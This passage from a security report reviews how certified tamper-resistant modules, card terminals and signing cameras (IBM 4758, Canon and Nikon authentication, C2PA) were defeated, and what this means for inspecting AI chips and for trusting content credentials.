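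In 2001 members of Ross Anderson's group at Cambridge extracted keys without touching the shell. Banks operated the module through IBM software called CCA, which accepted commands to create, combine and export keys. Bond's *Attacks on Cryptoprocessor Transaction Sets* showed that legitimate commands could make the module produce large numbers of unknown keys of the same type. An attacker then had to find only one of them. The cipher, DES, uses 56-bit keys, so finding a particular key can take up to 2⁵⁶ guesses. With 2¹⁴ keys as targets, finding one takes about 2⁴² guesses, roughly 16,000 times fewer.

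Clayton and Bond, in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, turned this into a practical attack that collected its data in a single ten-minute session. CCA was supposed to require at least two people for sensitive operations, but the attack needed only one insider with limited permissions. The equipment for finding the key cost $995, according to the researchers' summary, which Levy posted to a security mailing list.

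IBM replied that the attack assumed a trusted insider and that banks following standard practice would prevent it. It also said that the module's certification "remains unaffected". The University of Cambridge researchers agreed that they hadn't broken the certified hardware and firmware. They complained that nobody had validated CCA and that IBM's marketing made this hard for customers to notice. IBM released a fix in February 2002, and Arnold (2002), of IBM, said there had been no reported attacks using the method.

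Petrie and Aarne cite this case in a footnote as an older IBM module that "was broken". The shell held, so the case isn't evidence against tamper-responding shells. But an enclosure can't stop an attack that uses permitted commands, so the case is relevant to flexHEG, whose guarantee processor would also have to accept commands and updates from outside.

### Two certified payment terminals

*Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) describes attacks that reached valuable data in two card terminals without triggering their tamper sensors. The terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, were widely used in British shops, and the researchers bought them online for under $20 each. Both had switches or contacts to detect opening, and a main processor encased in resin. The Ingenico also had a fine wire mesh to detect drilling.

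These measures protected the banks' keys fairly well, but they didn't cover the wire between the terminal and the customer's card. British banks had chosen cheaper cards, so the card details and PIN crossed this wire unencrypted, and they were enough to make a counterfeit magnetic-strip card. The researchers tapped the wire with a bent paperclip in one terminal and a needle in the other. They repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop for the BBC, with the owner's consent, and recorded a journalist's PIN without setting off the sensors.

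Visa had approved both terminals. Its rules required a terminal to meet at least one of four conditions: defeating the tamper detection would cost over $25,000 per terminal, or inserting a PIN-stealing bug would be detectable, take more than ten hours or cost over $25,000. The researchers concluded that neither terminal met any of them.

The banks' trade association, APACS, replied that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed, that criminals had simpler methods and that few terminals had been compromised. In *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, Drimer and colleagues report that APACS wouldn't revoke its own Ingenico terminal approval, which was based on a secret report from an unnamed laboratory. They also mention court cases in which defendants were accused of using tampered terminals to steal eight-figure sums.

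### What a certificate measures

NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) sets out the current US standard, FIPS 140-3. The standard has four security levels and covers eleven areas, including physical security, software and key management. Utimaco (2021), which sells such modules, summarises the physical requirements of the previous version, FIPS 140-2, roughly as follows.

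| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade equipment |
| 2 | Locks or tamper evidence |
| 3 | Detection of and response to tampering with covers and doors |
| 4 | Detection and response over the whole enclosure, and protection against abnormal conditions such as extreme temperatures |

The 2025 edition of the ISO/IEC standard behind FIPS 140-3 specifies the same cryptographic techniques at all four levels, so a higher level doesn't mean stronger encryption. The levels also don't specify an attacker's budget. The FIPS 140-2 text that the storage company DataLocker reproduces in *FIPS 140-2 levels explained* requires a level 4 enclosure to have "a very high probability" of detecting penetration, but doesn't give a number. NIST warns that meeting the standard "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure".

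Buyers should also check which version of FIPS 140 a certificate refers to. According to Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*, FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026, and NIST says buyers shouldn't choose products from that list.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, rates attackers by adding up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that an attack needs. In the scheme's general scoring table, an attack that takes an expert (6 points) up to a month (4) with specialised equipment (4) and hard-to-get access (10) scores 24, which counts as "high" effort. If the attacker owns the device, access adds no points and the total falls to 14, which is only "moderate". A good rating that assumes limited access can therefore mislead a verifier whose opponent has custody of the chip.

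Makers normally choose and pay the laboratory under both schemes. Drimer and colleagues argue that makers therefore pick the most lenient one, and that the responsible agencies appear never to have withdrawn a laboratory's licence. GCHQ, the British agency that oversees Common Criteria certification, replied that its supervision counters this tendency. It also pointed out that the Ingenico terminal was only "evaluated" under the scheme and never "certified", so GCHQ hadn't supervised the evaluation. A customer could easily have missed that distinction. Drimer and colleagues proposed that certification include a reward for each flaw that outsiders find, set at $10,000 or $100,000 depending on the level of assurance.

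The first thing to check in an AI chip's certificate is what the evaluation covered. A certificate that covers only the guarantee processor provides no evidence about the wires that carry measurements to that processor. The certificate may also exclude the software that decides what the processor will sign, as the IBM certificate did.

### Random inspection and its limits

Enclosures can still be useful despite these failures. Los Alamos National Laboratory noted that defeating a seal doesn't necessarily defeat the whole security programme, because seals are only one part of it. Petrie and Aarne count four devices on sale with the highest FIPS 140 rating, from IBM and Private Machines, and know of no published break of any of them. It is unclear how strong this evidence is, because the makers disclose little about their designs. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best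 enclosures, but can't estimate the cost per device, which matters to an operator who has to open thousands of them.

Random inspection makes large-scale tampering riskier still. Suppose that an operator has altered 5% of 1,000 devices, and inspectors choose 60 at random and use a test that catches half of the altered ones. Each device they choose has a 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% chance of exposing the operator, so the chance of at least one detection is about

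1 − (1 − 0.025)⁶⁰ ≈ 78%.

The result depends heavily on how many devices the operator has to alter and how good the test is.

| Altered devices out of 1,000 | Share that the test catches | Chance of at least one detection in 60 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 95% |
| 50 | 50% | 78% |
| 50 | 5% | 14% |
| 5 | 50% | 14% |
| 1 | 50% | 3% |

Cankaya applies a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, under which cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. If the chance of detection is 78%, a penalty 1.3 times the gain is enough to deter a rational operator, but at 14% the penalty has to be more than seven times the gain. Random inspection is therefore a good defence against an operator who needs many altered chips, but not against one who needs only a single key.

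The 78% figure is also correct only if the test succeeds or fails independently on each device. An operator who has practised on copies will probably use the same method on all 50. If there is a 50% chance that this method always fools the test, and otherwise the test always catches it, the chance of detection falls to 48%, and inspecting more devices can't raise it above 50%.

False alarms are another problem. If the test wrongly flags 1% of untouched devices, an honest operator has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in 60 inspections. Cankaya warns that treating every fault as a violation would quickly destroy an agreement, while dismissing faults as accidents would give cheats an excuse. The parties would need to agree in advance how to investigate a suspicious device. They would also need a rule for missing devices, since Petrie and Aarne expect that a company might report altered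 devices as lost.

Before relying on such a calculation, a verifier has to measure how often the test catches tampering. A red team could alter some enclosures, mix them with untouched ones, and have inspectors try to identify the altered ones. This blind test would also measure the false alarm rate. Petrie and Aarne recommend red-team testing for any enclosure design.

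## Cameras that sign their pictures

Attackers defeated the British card terminals through the wire that carried data to a well-protected processor. A camera that signs its pictures has the same kind of gap, because the signature is not evidence of anything that happened before the camera computed it. Camera makers offer these signatures as a way to tell photographs from AI-generated images. The camera's owner may have the most to gain from signing a fake image, and has physical custody of the device.

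### From light to a credential

Nikon and Sony use the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. The standard defines a signed record, called a Content Credential, that accompanies the image.

1. The lens focuses light on the sensor, which turns it into numbers, and the camera's processor turns the numbers into an image file.
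2. The processor hashes the image and adds some statements, such as the time, the settings and the fact that the image came from a camera.
3. The camera signs the hash and the statements with a private key and attaches a certificate for the matching public key.
4. If someone edits the image in compatible software, the software adds its own signed record of the changes, which refers back to the camera's.
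5. The viewer's software hashes the image, checks the signatures, and checks that each certificate comes from a trusted issuer who hasn't revoked it.

This resembles attestation without a nonce. A newspaper can't send every camera a nonce just before something newsworthy happens, so the signature alone doesn't show when someone took the picture. The time in the record normally comes from the camera's clock, which the owner can set. An independent time-stamping service can sign the image's hash later, but that shows only that the picture existed by then.

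### Canon and Nikon lose their keys

In 2002, Canon began selling kits for checking its signed pictures. In its Original Data Security system, the camera used a secret key to compute a message authentication code (MAC) for the picture, and a smart card holding the same key checked the code on a computer. The 2007 version of the kit cost about $700. Computerworld reports that the Associated Press used the system.

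Japan's certification body, IPA, certified the system under Common Criteria on 30 August 2007, at the second-lowest of seven assurance levels. The evaluation considered a weak attacker, described in Canon's *EOS Original Data Security System Security Target* (2007) as an outsider with "no advanced technical knowledge" who alters a picture between the camera and the viewer. The document mentions the photographer only as someone who must stop others from swapping the smart card. The evaluated security functions did not include the card's tamper resistance, although anyone who can read a MAC key from a card can use it to forge pictures.

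On 30 November 2010 the Russian software company ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted keys from Canon cameras and used them to sign fake photos. One showed an astronaut planting the Soviet flag on the Moon. Another showed the Statue of Liberty with a sickle (Boing Boing, *Dmitry Sklyarov and co. crack Canon's "image verification" anti-photoshopping tool*, 2010). Dmitry Sklyarov, who did the work, got keys from ten models. Among the older ones, all cameras of the same model shared a key. Each newer camera had its own secret, but *Forging Canon Original Decision Data* (Sklyarov, 2011) reports that the secret from one was enough to forge data for any of the others.

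Sklyarov thought Canon could do nothing for existing models. For future ones, he recommended a separate chip that computes the code without exposing the key. He also advised Canon to stop its cameras from running other people's software, which could otherwise use the chip to sign a fake.

ElcomSoft had reported the flaw to Canon in September 2010. Canon eventually warned in *Alteration of image originality verification data* that all three of its checking kits could accept retouched images as authentic. It referred customers to the support centre and offered no fix. IPA revoked the certificate on 1 July 2011.

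Nikon's Image Authentication system used a public-key signature, so only the camera had to contain the signing key, not the checking software. ElcomSoft (2011) announced on 28 April that it had extracted that key too. ElcomSoft said that the flaw affected all nine current Nikon models with the feature, and that Nikon had given no meaningful response. The Digital Picture's *Nikon Posts Image Authentication Software Service Advisory* (2011) reproduces a notice in which Nikon's American branch acknowledged the reports but offered no fix.

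### A valid signature on the wrong picture

Nikon tried again on 27 August 2025 with new firmware for its Z6III, the first product to support the Nikon Authenticity Service. Nikon aimed the service, which follows the C2PA standard, mainly at media organisations and creators whose work requires a high level of trust. The photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw within about a week.

The Z6III can combine several exposures into one picture, and the photographer can use an existing raw file as the first. Z System User's *Content Inauthentication* explains that the camera didn't check whether that file was authentic. Horshack first got a valid credential for a picture from a camera without C2PA support. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he later got one for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signed version was an exact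 digital copy, made without photographing a screen.

No key leaked in this case. As with the IBM 4758, the attacker used a function the device was designed to provide. Storing the key in a more secure chip would not have helped, because the camera's own software requested the signature.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) notes that Nikon had described the function as a beta version. The company suspended the service on 5 September and later that month told users it would invalidate every certificate it had issued, so honest photographers lost their credentials along with Horshack.

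Revocation was also only partly effective. A camera that already had a certificate could keep signing pictures as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's cloud service. More importantly, the available checking tools didn't look for revoked certificates unless the user changed a setting. When Horshack changed it, his forgeries failed verification. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the revocation check automatic, and told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could. heise online's *Photo news* reported that some test sites still accepted the forged images.

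The service was still disabled almost a year later, on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

### Photographing a screen

A forger can avoid both kinds of technical attack by photographing an AI-generated picture displayed on a good monitor or printed on paper. The key stays secret, the image comes from the sensor, the signature is valid, and every statement in the credential may be true.

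The forgery succeeds because the viewer draws a conclusion that the credential doesn't support. The credential supports only the claim that this sensor recorded this light. To conclude that the event happened, the viewer also has to assume that the light came from the event. That assumption is also false for a staged scene or an old photograph with a false caption, and a stronger signature can't change that.

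C2PA's technical specification is consistent with the weaker statement. The coalition says that its standard doesn't judge whether provenance information is true. A successful check shows that the information belongs to the image, has the correct form and hasn't changed since someone signed it. Viewers still have to decide whether to believe the signer.

Marketing tends to go further. On its Canadian website, Nikon says it is committed to protecting news organisations and photographers from "the risks of AI-generated misinformation and fabricated images". Sony opened its Camera Verify service to individual photographers in December 2026, and Pageau (2026) reports in *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers* that they can share the results of a check as a web page. In *Camera Authenticity Solution*, Sony promises to show that "the image was captured with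 a camera", which is close to what a sound credential can establish. Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* calls this "photo proof" in its headline and "proof of capture" in its summary. "Proof of capture" is more accurate, but a photograph of a fake image on a monitor is also a capture.

### Which repairs help with which weakness

| Repair | Leaked key | Signing the wrong input | Photographed screen |
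|---|---|---|---|
| Separate chip for the key | Makes extraction harder | No help | No help |
| PUF key in the sensor | Makes extraction harder | Helps if the camera signs only images that the sensor has authenticated | No help |
| Revocation | Limits the damage after discovery | Limits the damage after discovery | Helps only if someone exposes the forger |
| Depth data | No help, since the forger can sign invented depths | Helps only if the camera compares the depths with the final image | Can expose a flat picture |
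| Edit history | No help | No help | No help |

Depth data is the only repair aimed at photographed screens. Sony says that its "3D verification technology" can confirm that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a screen. How well any such check works depends on distance. Suppose a camera compares the views through two sides of its lens, a distance *b* apart. With focal length *f*, an object at distance *Z* shifts between the two views by

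*f* × *b*/*Z*

on the sensor, compared with an object infinitely far away. If *f* is 50 millimetres and *b* is 12 millimetres, objects at 2 metres and 2.2 metres shift by amounts that differ by 27 micrometres, or about five pixels on a typical professional camera. Everything between 100 metres and the horizon falls within 6 micrometres, about one pixel.

A camera that measures depth can easily tell a nearby person from a poster, but a distant explosion looks almost as flat as a poster. The camera could still detect that a monitor is only a metre away, unless the forger used a lens to make it appear distant. Genuine pictures of documents and murals are also flat, so a depth check may reject them. It can't detect a staged scene, because the actors are really in front of the camera. A newsroom would need to know how often the check accepts a screen and how often it rejects a real scene, based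 on tests that include people trying to fool it.

A key in the sensor would protect an earlier part of the chain. In *Implementation of an Image Tampering Detection System with a CMOS Image Sensor* (2024), researchers at Ritsumeikan University in Japan built a PUF from tiny differences between a sensor's pixels. Their prototype computes a MAC for each image, and an isolated part of the receiving computer's processor checks it. Altered images failed the check. The team also found a way to compute the MAC with 576 bits of extra memory instead of the 3 million needed to store a whole image, so the circuit could plausibly fit on a sensor. The prototype's circuit was still on a separate controller.

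The Ritsumeikan researchers wanted to stop attackers from changing images on the cable between a sensor and a computer, for example to make an AI system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A camera maker could use the same method against Horshack's attack by having the camera refuse to sign any image without a valid code from its own sensor. The camera would also have to keep track of the image through every later step, including multiple exposures. Checking the sensor's code requires the secret key, so the public would still depend on the camera's final signature. The sensor would also produce a valid code for a photo of a screen.

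Revocation is harder for photographs than for websites, because people want to rely on a photograph for decades. Someone with a stolen key can sign a new fake and give it an old date. Without independent time stamps, the camera maker can't tell that fake from a genuine picture and has to revoke both or neither. Schneier (2011), in *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked*, recalls proposing a hash chain some fifteen years earlier to limit the damage from a leaked key. Each picture's record in the chain includes a hash of the previous record. A thief can't insert a fake into last year's pictures without changing every later record, and anyone who kept a copy of a later hash would notice.

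News agencies routinely crop and brighten pictures, and a scheme that only checks whether a file has changed would reject all of these edited pictures. A signed edit history lets the viewer see what each program recorded and, if the original is available, compare the edited picture with it. But each entry is only as reliable as the software that signed it. Anyone can also remove the whole history, which leaves an image that looks like one from a camera that doesn't sign its pictures.

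### What a credential is worth to a newsroom

Z System User calls Horshack's method convoluted and thinks most people wouldn't attempt it, but argues that authentication has to be "100% secure" against such edge cases. That standard is right for a picture that could decide a trial, but too strict for a picture desk sorting thousands of submissions, where a credential can be useful without being proof.

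Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are fakes. If 30% of the genuine pictures come from signing cameras and 1% of the fakes have a valid credential, the newsroom will have 270 genuine signed pictures and one signed fake. A credential then reduces the chance that a picture is fake from 10% to about 0.4%. The lack of a credential raises it only slightly, to about 14%, because 99 of the 729 unsigned pictures are fakes. Rejecting every unsigned picture would mean rejecting 630 genuine ones.

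The benefit disappears if forgers can easily get credentials. If all 100 forgers got them, 27% of the signed pictures would be fakes, and a signed picture would be more likely to be fake than the average submission. This could happen if someone turned a method like Horshack's into a simple program, or if photographing a screen worked well enough. Assuming that the forger can get a credential is also more realistic for a single picture that could start a war or move a market, because anyone who fakes such a picture has good reason to make the effort.

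For those pictures, the credential may be most useful as a record of provenance. If it identifies the camera, an editor can ask the photographer for that camera and for the frames taken just before and after, then compare those frames with pictures from other people who were there. A forger would have to fake all of this evidence consistently, while an honest photographer probably already has the camera and the frames.
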